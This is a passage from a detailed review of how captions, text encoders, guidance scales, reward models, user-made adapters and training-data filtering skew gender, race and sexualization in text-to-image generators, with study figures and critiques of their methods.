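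The formula measures only distance from an even split, so it can't detect a reversal. A job that went from 20% women in the data to 80% in the output would score zero. The researchers therefore left out jobs where the majority changed between the training and generated images, so their averages don't reflect this kind of departure from the data.

The full study covered 62 jobs and used four prompts: "a photo of the face of" someone with the job, "a portrait photo of" them, and photos of them smiling or at work. The researchers generated 500 images for each job and prompt and compared them with up to 500 training images per job, selected in four ways.

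| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions containing the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Most of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts. One reason is that people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated a gender, but only 30% of those for male mechanics did.

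Suppose there are 100 pictures of mechanics, 80 of men and 20 of women. At those rates, 56 of the men and about six of the women have captions without a gender word. Women are 20% of all the mechanics but about 10% of those captioned just "mechanic". A generator that learned perfectly from these pictures and captions would draw women about 10% of the time when asked for "a mechanic". An auditor who compared its output with all 100 pictures would find that it had amplified the imbalance.

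A job title can also mean different things in captions and prompts. Captions containing "president" often refer to the head of a company or a local association, but Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader when given the word. Choosing captions by their similarity to the prompt brought the training images closer to that meaning.

Matching worked better for some prompts than others. For "a photo of the face of", amplification in version 1.4 fell from 10.24 to 1.11 points, which was not significantly different from zero. For "a portrait photo of", it fell from 17.57 to 8.72. The same model generated mostly men for "a portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "a photo of an attorney at work", so something other than missing gender words is involved.

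All these comparisons change the baseline used to measure the generator's output, but not the output itself. They show that the model may have learned the data quite faithfully, but a person who types "engineer" still gets 10% women from a corpus with 25%. The fall to 4.35 points therefore changes how the skew is explained but does not reduce it.

The researchers also used the training captions, word for word, as prompts and generated ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. When a caption did state a gender, the image matched it 98% of the time. Since the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the wording of prompts causes much of the apparent amplification. The test may slightly understate amplification, because the model had trained on many of these captions and could have partly memorized the images.

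### Changing only the captions

If the way captions mention gender affects what a generator learns, rewriting the captions should change its output. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* by further training copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million LAION images, in the same order, but with different captions. One copy used the original alt-text, another used long descriptions by InternVL2, an AI model that can read images, and a third used InternVL2 descriptions of random lengths.

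The researchers then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and labelled gender with FairFace. Before the extra training, 52% of the people in the model's images were men, compared with 68% in the training images for these occupations.

| Captions used in training | Men's share of gendered references in captions | Men in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original alt-text | 41% | 62% |
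| Long machine-written captions | 68% | 70% |
| Machine-written captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

The captions probably explain the difference between 62% and 70%, because the copies had the same starting point, pictures and training settings. But Brack and colleagues did not set out to change only the gender words. Machine-written captions are also longer and more accurate than alt-text, and either difference could have affected the result.

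The alt-text row is the most informative. Men appeared in 68% of the pictures but accounted for only 41% of the gendered references, which fits the finding that captions for men often leave gender out. Yet training on those captions made the model draw more men. The model evidently learned from the people in the pictures as well as from the gender words beside them. Brack and colleagues suspect that the pictures are the main influence, though the correlation they found was not particularly strong.

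One part of the result doesn't fit the explanation based on missing gender words. If alt-text doesn't state gender when the person is a man, a model trained on it should draw more men for a plain job title than a model whose captions state gender consistently, but the alt-text model drew fewer. Perhaps the model learned less from noisy alt-text and so stayed closer to its original 52%. Training from scratch would help settle this, but the researchers reused an existing model to save computing power.

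The averages also hide some large mismatches. Men made up fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions, but about 80% of those in the generated images. Brack and colleagues note that psychologists were rare in their dataset, so the model may have relied on what it had learned before. Whatever the cause, a developer who balanced the gender words in the captions might still get unbalanced pictures.

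### The text encoder's own associations

In both studies, the prompt passed through a text encoder that neither team had trained. The encoder's associations can therefore affect the picture even when the captions used to train the rest of the generator are balanced.

*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) measured such associations in CLIP by comparing the embedding of a job title with the embeddings of the same title preceded by "male" and by "female".

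| Job | Similarity to "male" version | Similarity to "female" version |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 |
| Chef | 0.954 | 0.918 |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 |
| Librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 |

The male version is closer even for "librarian", a job most people would associate with women. Such small differences in similarity are by themselves weak evidence of how many men a generator will draw, so the next step is to compare them with actual images.

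*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much closer the text embedding of each of 80 occupations lay to the average picture of one gender than to that of the other, and generated 500 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion. Occupations with a larger difference in the encoder had images more skewed toward one gender. This correlation doesn't show that the encoder caused the skew, since the encoder and the image network both learned from web data with similar associations.

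The paper also concludes that the image network amplifies the encoder's skew, because for six occupations the gap between male and female was larger among image embeddings than among text embeddings. But distances between texts and distances between images may not be on the same scale, even in CLIP's shared space, so the comparison is too weak to show how much the image network adds.

The same paper's experiment is more convincing. The researchers retrained the encoder, but not the image network, so that a neutral job title would be equally far from the average pictures of men and women. Their gender bias score, where zero means equal numbers of men and women, fell from 0.73 to 0.30 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 for version 2.1. If the score is the difference between the two shares, 0.73 means a split of about 87 to 13, and 0.30 means 65 to 35. The race bias score for version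 1.5 fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

This shows that changing the encoder can change who appears, but it doesn't prove that the encoder created the original skew. A push towards women in the encoder could instead be offsetting a bias towards men in the image network. The effect was much smaller on 30 job-related prompts taken from a LAION dataset, where the score fell from 0.61 to 0.48.

The timing of the switch also mattered. Han and colleagues used the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps and the retrained one for the rest. When they switched much later, the bias was about as high as without retraining. By then the features that mark gender, such as hair and facial shape, had formed and were hard to reverse.

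Newer generators often combine CLIP with a language model such as T5. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) shows that CLIP can still influence the picture in one that uses both, FLUX.1-dev, by steering gender and race through changes to only the single CLIP vector that summarizes the whole prompt. As with *LightFair*, steering a picture through CLIP doesn't establish that its bias began there.

The encoder's associations most likely come from its own training data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets, associated groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. The choice of dataset predicted the results better than anything else about a model, while its architecture made little difference.

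Datasets that developers filtered to improve performance tended to produce more biased models, especially when a neural network did the filtering. Ghate and colleagues compared existing models, so other differences between the datasets could be responsible. Their tests also measure pleasantness, not which gender a generator draws for a job. But their result fits Girrbach and colleagues' finding that larger image generators were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

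### Associations through other words

Counting how often women appear with the word "assistant" misses associations formed through a third word. Suppose a rare job title hardly ever appears with a recognizable person but often appears with "hard hat", and "hard hat" usually appears with men. A model could learn to draw men for that job after seeing few pictures of anyone doing it.

Words in the prompt unrelated to the job can have the same effect. *How Bias Binds* (2025) compared the CLIP embeddings of individual words with average embeddings for "female" and "male" images. "Pink" was close to the female average, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to the male one. A prompt for an assistant in a pink shirt may therefore produce a woman more often than a prompt for an assistant in an orange shirt, though neither mentions gender.

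These similarities illustrate how indirect associations could skew generated pictures, but they don't measure how much of the skew those associations cause. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* names indirect associations as a likely part of what its regression doesn't explain, and leaves modelling them to future work. A causal test would have to change how often two words appear together in the training captions while keeping the people in the pictures the same.

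### How guidance changes the mix

Guidance is easier to test because researchers can change its strength without retraining the model. In theory, a higher guidance scale makes the less common gender even rarer, as in the earlier nurse calculation.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate this effect from the rest of the model's bias:

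total bias = (share at scale w − share at reference scale) + (share at reference scale − target share)

The first bracket is the bias that guidance adds, and the second is the bias of the underlying model. For an ordinary model, the reference scale is 1, which means no extra guidance. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a model draws 40% women without extra guidance and 25% at its usual guidance scale. The underlying model accounts for 10 points of the 25-point shortfall, and guidance accounts for the other 15.

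The researchers tested three open generators on 33 occupations, with 300 images per occupation at each of five scales. In a version of FLUX.2, the share of women in each occupation's images varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between scales of 1 and 5, a range that includes the default of 4. At the most skewed scale, an average of about 94% of images showed the same gender.

This effect is substantial but much smaller than the idealized formula for guidance predicts. Most of the change occurred at low guidance scales. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was less affected over the range tested, which began at 2.5, so its users would see less difference between ordinary settings.

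The effect of guidance depends on the imbalance in the data. Kim and colleagues applied an older form of guidance, which uses a separate classifier to steer the image, to a model trained on photographs of celebrities. As they raised the guidance scale from 0 to 13, the share of women varied by 20.6 points for "smiling", which is weakly linked to gender in that dataset, and by 39.2 points for "blond hair", which is strongly linked. In Stable Diffusion 3, the shares of four racial groups also shifted with the scale, with a range of 20.2 points on the researchers' measure.

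The gender figures may overstate the harm done by guidance. Pictures made with little guidance are often less clear, so CLIP, which labelled them, may mislabel more of them. Random mistakes would pull their measured shares towards 50%. But the researchers also adjusted the blank prompt that guidance uses for comparison, and this cut the range in FLUX.2 from 15.9 to 8.4 points. Labelling errors alone could hardly explain that improvement, because image quality changed little.

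Changing the guidance scale can unbalance even a corrected model. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned for equal representation at a guidance scale of 7.5. The share of women in its images varied by an average of 19.3 percentage points when the scale changed. A user who raises the scale to get a sharper picture may therefore undo part of the correction without knowing it.

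Checking for this takes a lot of images. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a margin of error for the largest gap found across several scales:

margin = √[ln(2K / α) / (2N)]

Here K is the number of scales, N is the number of images at each, and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. With five scales, 100 images at each and α = 0.05, the margin is 16 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 1,060 images per scale for each prompt. Rahman and colleagues propose training a smaller model to predict the results instead. Their audit reuses the same starting noise at every scale, so differences between the images come from guidance.

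### Why guidance favours men

Kim and colleagues found that guidance does not exaggerate male and female majorities equally. They compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, with four prompts each, and used American workforce figures to determine which gender was the majority.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: cases where guidance added men | 75.0% | 96.2% |
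| Mostly female jobs: cases where guidance added women | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average increase in men, where guidance added them | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average increase in women, where guidance added them | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

In FLUX.2, guidance lowered the share of women in most cases involving mostly female jobs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to what the model draws from a blank prompt. Guidance moves the image away from that, and they infer that both FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3 lean towards women when the prompt is blank. If so, a job has to be more female than the blank prompt, rather than just over half female, for guidance to add women. The turning point was 61% women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2.

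Under the idealized formula, guidance could reverse a majority. Suppose 55% of the pictures for a job show women, but 63% of the pictures for a blank prompt do. Dividing the job's share by the blank prompt's share gives 0.87 for women (55/63) and 1.22 for men (45/37). At a scale of 4, guidance multiplies the original odds of showing a woman by the cube of 0.87/1.22, and the share of women falls from 55% to about 31%. Real models shift less, but in the same direction.

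To test the explanation, the researchers moved the blank prompt's embedding towards "male" and left the user's prompt unchanged. The turning points fell to 52% and 50%. The difference between the effects on men and women shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 in FLUX.2. Because only the blank prompt changed, the results are causal evidence that the blank prompt contributes to the extra men. This effect may partly explain why Girrbach and colleagues found that newer models exaggerate male majorities much more consistently than female ones. But more than half of the difference remained in FLUX.2, so the blank prompt cannot be the only cause.

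## How quality scores and fine-tuning add to the skew

Developers use strong guidance partly because people like the results. In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), users choosing between pictures that one generator had made at different guidance scales usually preferred a scale of 9 to a scale of 3. Developers also train programs to predict which pictures people will like, then use the scores to select training images, pick the best of several finished pictures or tune the generator. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, report that most open models on LMArena, a popular leaderboard, have had some tuning of this kind. If the scores depend on who is in the picture or what they are wearing, tuning can add a skew that the training images didn't have.

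### Aesthetic scores

The simplest of these programs rate a picture without considering the prompt. One of them, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, selected the images on which Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made it. The predictor is a small network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and predicts a rating from 1 to 10. About 60% of its training images were photographs from an English-language competition website, rated by the site's members. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, and 18 volunteers rated the remainder. Schuhmann acknowledged basing several design choices on his personal taste.

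Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of 1.2 billion LAION images that scored at least 4.5 for quality with those of the 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Captions mentioning women were more common in the top group than expected by chance, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The top group had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", nine with "transgender" and none with "nonbinary".

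Selecting images this way raises the share of captions that mention women, so it can't explain why generators draw so many male engineers. It may strengthen the link between women and attractive, posed portraits, though the audit didn't test that. The score doesn't simply reward nudity. Among paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, only three of 1,923 nudes reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. The 6.5 threshold keeps only about one image in 2,000. Researchers often fine-tune models on that small set, but the results are less informative about the much larger sets that developers use for the first round of training.

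### How PickScore learns from choices

A reward model usually takes both the prompt and the picture as input. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore, one of the most widely used, on 583,747 comparisons that 4,375 users made in a web app called Pick-a-Pic. The user writes a prompt, the app shows two pictures, and the user picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt.

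They started from a version of CLIP and kept its structure. The score of image y for prompt x is

s(x, y) = T × (text embedding of x · image embedding of y)

where T is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The predicted probability that a user will prefer the first of two images is

P = exp[s(x, y₁)] / (exp[s(x, y₁)] + exp[s(x, y₂)])

Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match what users chose. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, and an image that scores one point higher is given a 73% chance of being chosen.

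On new comparisons, PickScore predicted which picture someone had chosen with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people guessing what someone else had chosen and 56.8% for random guesses. It can also improve results without retraining. When Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures for a prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore, human judges preferred it to an ordinary picture 71% of the time.

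### Sexual images in the choices

The app blocked prompts containing words from a list of sexual and other unsafe phrases, and Kirstain and colleagues banned users who made such images. They acknowledged that some unsafe prompts and images remained. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons each, using an object detector to list what the winning pictures showed. Pictures of women often contained nudity or lingerie. The winning picture for "Japanese redhead woman" showed a naked person, and the winner for "An asian woman" was also sexualized. The researchers also found pornography and child sexual abuse material, and Kirstain and colleagues took the dataset offline when they learned of this.

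If a user types "An asian woman" and picks a sexualized picture over an ordinary one, training on that choice can raise the scores PickScore gives sexualized pictures for that innocent prompt. The word filter may have made such cases more common, because people who wanted sexual pictures had to ask for them in harmless words.

Explicit prompts can have a similar effect through the embeddings. If a user asks for a nude woman in words the filter misses and picks the more explicit picture, training moves the embedding of that kind of picture closer to the prompt's. The embedding for "a woman holding a book" lies in roughly the same direction, since both prompts describe a woman, so the nude picture's score for the innocent prompt is likely to rise too. Comparisons in which users with innocent prompts chose the clothed woman would counteract this only if the data has enough of them.

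The audit makes both explanations plausible but proves neither. Abdel Magid and colleagues looked only at winning pictures, while PickScore learns from the difference between winner and loser. If both pictures for "An asian woman" showed a woman in underwear, the choice between them doesn't indicate whether the user wanted underwear. Researchers could test the explanations more directly by measuring how often sexualized pictures win against ordinary ones, or by retraining PickScore without the sexual examples.

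### Optimizing a picture for its score

*Bias at the End of the Score* shows what PickScore does to innocent prompts in practice. The researchers used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and alters the random noise from which it makes a picture. They chose three fast generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) that turn noise into a finished picture in one step. This makes it practical to calculate how a small change in the noise would affect the score. The program then changes the noise in the direction that raises it:

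new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × R(image, prompt)]

R is the reward model's score, λ sets its weight, η sets the size of each change, and K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. The program repeats this 100 times for each picture.

The prompts asked for a "full body photo" of a female or male person. Some also specified one of six racial groups, one of 35 situations (such as riding a bike or eating a pizza), or both. None mentioned clothing. The researchers measured each picture before and after optimization with the skin-exposure ratio described earlier and an NSFW classifier. They counted a picture as flagged if the classifier rated it above its lowest level.

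PickScore increased both measures more than any other reward. After optimization, the share of pictures flagged by the classifier rose by an average of about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In the worst combination, PickScore with PixArt-α, the share rose by 25 points. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

NSFW classifiers wrongly flag women more often, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result. The same classifier judged the pictures before and after, so a constant error would cancel out, and the skin measure doesn't use that classifier at all. The researchers also tried a reward that had learned from no data and depended only on the amount of fine detail in the picture. It raised the two measures less than PickScore did, so the optimization method isn't solely responsible. (The paper describes this reward in one place as encouraging fine detail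 and in another as discouraging it.)

### Changes of race and gender

The same study tested whether optimization changes who is in the picture when the prompt names only a job. To get starting noise that produced a varied set of people, the researchers first made reference pictures for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 jobs, using explicit prompts such as "a photo of an Asian female doctor". They then searched for noise that would produce a similar person from a prompt naming only the job, and optimized that noise as before. Like Bianchi and colleagues, they classified race and gender with averaged CLIP embeddings.

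| Reward model | Non-white people classified as white after optimization |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

HPS (Human Preference Score) and ImageReward learned from people's rankings of generated pictures. With either score, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people ended up classified as white, while white people almost always stayed white. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP changed more than 26%.

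When the researchers lowered the score instead of raising it, most non-white people kept their classification. The direction of the change therefore depended on the reward. Noise chosen to produce a Black doctor is unusual, and if any large change to it brought back the generator's default white doctor, lowering the score would have done so too. The 80% figure comes from specially selected noise and 100 rounds of optimization, so someone who generates four pictures and keeps the one with the highest score would see a much smaller effect.

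The researchers also scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward gave white people the highest average scores and Asian people the lowest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". For jobs, the reward models tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of the job's American workers. The exceptions all favored men, who scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs. Gender had less effect when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which give the model other evidence that the person fits the prompt.

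### What retraining can do to a small preference

Because ReNO changes only the noise, these results don't show how a generator would behave after training on the same scores. Theory suggests that training could turn even a small difference in scores into a large skew. Developers usually reward high scores but penalize the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the ideal result of such training:

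tuned p(image | text) ∝ original p(image | text) × exp[R(image, text) / β]

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a generator draws men for 60% of doctors, and pictures of men score half a point higher than otherwise similar pictures of women. The tuned generator would draw men for 71% of doctors at β = 1 and 92% at β = 0.25.

In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved that, with no penalty, a generator maximizes its average score by always producing the single highest-scoring image. Asked for a doctor, it would always draw the same one, with the same gender and race, even if the reward model treated all groups equally on average. Real training stops well short of this limit, but both teams found that tuned generators produced less varied pictures.

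### The preference for attractive faces

Before retraining generators on reward scores and examining the faces they produced, Mannering and colleagues tested whether people's judgments of image quality depend on how attractive the person pictured is. Forty-seven participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces, then rated how attractive the faces were. They believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs of celebrities. Comparing only the real photographs avoids most differences in image quality, and participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge "image fidelity/quality". Because they rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, the rankings may have influenced the ratings.

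To test whether reward models had learned the same preference, the researchers made 16,000 pictures by editing 100 celebrity portraits, changing one of 40 attributes at a time by varying amounts. They then calculated how closely each model's scores followed the strength of each edit, using the prompt "a photo of a face" for every model that needed one. The table gives the correlations for "attractive" and "young" where these were among a model's five strongest.

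| Scoring program | "Attractive" | "Young" | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | – | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 0.56 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 0.37 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | – | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | – | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | – | – | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | – | – | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

The first five programs learned from people's choices between generated pictures. Mannering and colleagues treat the last two as controls that did not learn from such choices, and conclude that the preference for attractive faces comes from the people choosing.

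CLIP is a good control for PickScore, which is CLIP with further training on people's choices. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is less suitable because it also learned from human ratings, as Taylor and colleagues documented. Its results show that not every kind of human rating produces the pattern, but they can't show what happens without human judgments. Mannering and colleagues see no clear pattern in the predictor's strongest correlations, but these include blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and the absence of a moustache, all of which are more typical of women in celebrity photographs. This fits the finding that the captions of its top-scoring images mention women unusually often.

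The editing software may have changed other things along with attractiveness, such as age or image quality, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on two collections of real photographs. In both, its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35. This effect is weaker than the one in the edited images, but it doesn't depend on the editing.

Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2.1 score and a smaller face generator to raise its PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became noticeably younger and more often female. Some non-white faces from the smaller generator also became white. These experiments cover only faces, but they show that tuning a generator on reward scores can change who it draws.

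Optimization could even override the prompt. For "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α produced faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of noise optimization with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. In a related test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male.

ImageReward had the opposite effect on the job pictures, where many women became men. Differences between the reward models or the prompts may explain this. A score that reflects common associations could favour men for "doctor" and young women for "face", so a generator tuned on it might exaggerate both stereotypes.

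These findings may explain the unusually attractive faces that Alvero and colleagues found in 27 generators. Web pictures and aesthetic filtering could produce the same result, so this isn't necessarily the main explanation.

### Add-on models and their tags

Users also tune generators themselves, usually without a reward model. Many use LoRA, which trains a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. A user can train an adapter on a small set of captioned images to generate pictures of a particular person or in a particular style. Even fine-tuning on safe images can raise a model's rate of unsafe output.

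Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied 231,252 models on CivitAI, a large website for sharing such models. Adapters made up 96% of them, and 15% of the adapters copied a real person's appearance. Many people use the site to make sexual pictures on purpose, so its high share of explicit images is weak evidence of unrequested sexualization. The researchers also tested neutral prompts, giving the ten most downloaded full models the single words "woman" and "man" with the same settings and starting noise. Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of these models derive, showed a smaller gap. The contrast in the downloaded models was stark, but the test produced only a handful of pictures.

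Captions are one possible cause of the skew. Writing them by hand is slow, so people use automatic taggers, many of which learned their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image site. Danbooru has many tags for sexual content and relatively few for subjects such as nature or art history. Because a tagger can use only the tags it learned, one trained on Danbooru may put sexual labels on pictures that another program would describe more plainly. CLIP Interrogator, the main alternative, has no explicit sexual terms in its vocabulary.

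Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the tagging system for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator's. Among models of real people, 42.6% had Danbooru tags. About half of all models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category.

These numbers measure how far the vocabulary has spread, not how much harm it does. The 42.6% includes harmless tags such as "red dress". A sexual tag may also accurately describe a pornographic training image. The problem is then the creator's choice of pictures, which a different tagger wouldn't fix. To isolate the tagger's effect, researchers could train two adapters on the same ordinary photographs, one with Danbooru tags and one with plain captions, and compare the images they generate from neutral prompts.

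CivitAI has since banned models of real people, but the ban can't remove copies that users had already downloaded, and about 5,000 of the models reappeared on another site, Hugging Face.

### Repairing the scores

Changing the question that raters answer is one way to improve a reward model. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, participants favoured attractive faces less when they ranked pictures by fidelity or quality than when they ranked them by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). ImageReward's raters were told to consider fidelity, fit to the prompt and harmlessness, and its scores correlated less with attractiveness than those of the other four preference models. Yet ImageReward was among the worst models for turning Black people white, so instructions that reduce one bias can leave another in place.

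Developers can also correct the scores afterwards. Mannering and colleagues used a second program to estimate the attractiveness A of each face, then adjusted the reward score S:

corrected score = S + b₀A + b₁

They chose b₀ and b₁ to keep the corrected score close to the original while making it carry as little information as possible about attractiveness. For HPSv3 scores of faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction needs only 1,000 images from each generator for calibration, but any bias in the program that estimates attractiveness carries over into the corrected scores. It also corrects only for the trait that the developer thought to measure. A similar correction for skin exposure might reduce PickScore's effect on women's clothing, although it would have to allow for prompts such as "a swimmer". Other researchers tune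 the generator to fix only the over-sexualized part of a picture.

Another approach keeps the score but limits how much the generator changes. The usual way is to penalize it for moving away from the original model, but Jena and colleagues found that the right penalty strength varied between models and that each trial took 32 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, needs no further training. It relies mainly on the original generator for the early steps of each picture, which determine the overall composition, and shifts to the tuned one for the later steps, which add detail. Since the features that mark gender also form early, this might preserve the original mix of men and women, including any existing skew.

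Liu and colleagues instead reward variety during training. Their method, DRIFT, generates a group of pictures for each prompt and gives a bonus to those that differ from the rest. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding and leaves out pictures with extreme scores. It increased diversity by 4% to 81% over other methods at the same level of reward. That measure covers visual variety in general, not gender or race, so a set of doctors could score well by varying in pose, lighting and background even if all of them were white men.

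## Filtering sexual images out of the training data

Before training an image generator, a developer can run an NSFW classifier over the training images and delete every picture it flags. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Stability AI did it for Stable Diffusion 2.0 the same year. Correcting a reward model, by contrast, doesn't change what the generator has already learned from its training images.

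Filtering makes a generator less likely to draw nudity when a user asks for it. It is less clear whether filtering helps users who didn't ask for nudity. The filters also tend to delete harmless pictures of women along with the pornography.

### One generator, seven corpora

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, PRX, separately on seven datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. PRX is a flow-matching model with 1.2 billion parameters that uses the language model T5-Gemma as its text encoder.

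The researchers began with 7.94 million AI-generated pictures from three public datasets. LlavaGuard, an AI model that checks images against nine categories of unsafe content, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. Of the flagged pictures, 28% showed nudity, 14% showed other sexual content, and 38%, the largest group, showed weapons or drugs. The researchers removed all 96,000 to make a corpus with no flagged pictures, and added duplicates of the flagged pictures to make corpora in which 5% and 9.6% were flagged. The other three corpora were smaller, with 100,000 or a million pictures.

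After 100,000 training steps, each model generated 10,000 pictures. Only 1,000 of the prompts were safe. The other 9,000 were "adversarial", meaning they were written to produce unsafe pictures, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard then classified the pictures.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all categories | Nudity | Other sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
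| 1.2% | 20.6% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% |

Three other safety classifiers also rated the pictures. The share flagged as unsafe for the 0% corpus ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, but every classifier flagged more pictures at 1.2% than at 0%, and more again at 5%.

Friedrich and colleagues describe the rise in flagged images, from 1.2% of the training data to 20.6% of the outputs, as a 17-fold amplification. That overstates the effect of the data, because nine in ten prompts asked for something unsafe and most of the 20.6% remained after the flagged training images were removed.

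Nudity and sexual content increased most when the training data included unsafe images. Raising the share of unsafe images from 0% to 1.2% increased the two categories' combined share of the outputs by half, from 5.1% to 7.7%, while the other seven categories together rose by only 12%. A model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can more easily put together a humiliating scene from ordinary people and objects.

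The researchers summarize the results from all seven corpora with a curve:

unsafe outputs (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ)

Here p is the percentage of unsafe training images and n is 1.16. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowers the predicted rate by less than one point, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowers it by more than five. A filter that caught only half of the unsafe images in the original corpus would achieve less than 40% of that reduction. The researchers later trained a model on a corpus with 0.6% unsafe images, and its results were consistent with this prediction.

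The rate may level off partly because of the experiment's design. The datasets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe pictures repeat the same 96,000 unsafe pictures many times, and using new ones instead of repeats might have raised the rate further.

### Proportion, number and exposure

The researchers also tested whether the number of unsafe pictures or their share of the corpus matters. The rate was 26.2% when all 96,000 unsafe pictures were in a corpus of one million, and 20.6% when they were in a corpus of eight million. When the unsafe share stayed at 1.2%, corpora of one million and eight million gave similar rates. Doubling the size of a corpus without changing its unsafe share should therefore give about the same rate.

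All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller corpus saw each unsafe picture more often, which complicates the comparison. To separate proportion from exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained the model with the 0.6% corpus for twice as long. Its rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. By then it had seen unsafe pictures about as many times as the 1.2% model had in its normal training, and that model's rate on the same prompts was 20.0%. The 1.2-point difference favours proportion as the explanation, but chance could produce a gap that small, and they ran the longer training only once.

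The main comparison, between 0% and 1.2%, is more reliable. The researchers trained five models on each of the two corpora and generated five sets of pictures from each model. The average rate was 17.7% for the 0% models and 21.8% for the 1.2% models, and every set from the 0% models had a lower rate than every set from the 1.2% models. For both corpora, the first row of the published results grid is identical to the first column, which is probably a copying error. The estimates of run-to-run variation are therefore doubtful, but the difference between the averages is close to the original gap of four points.

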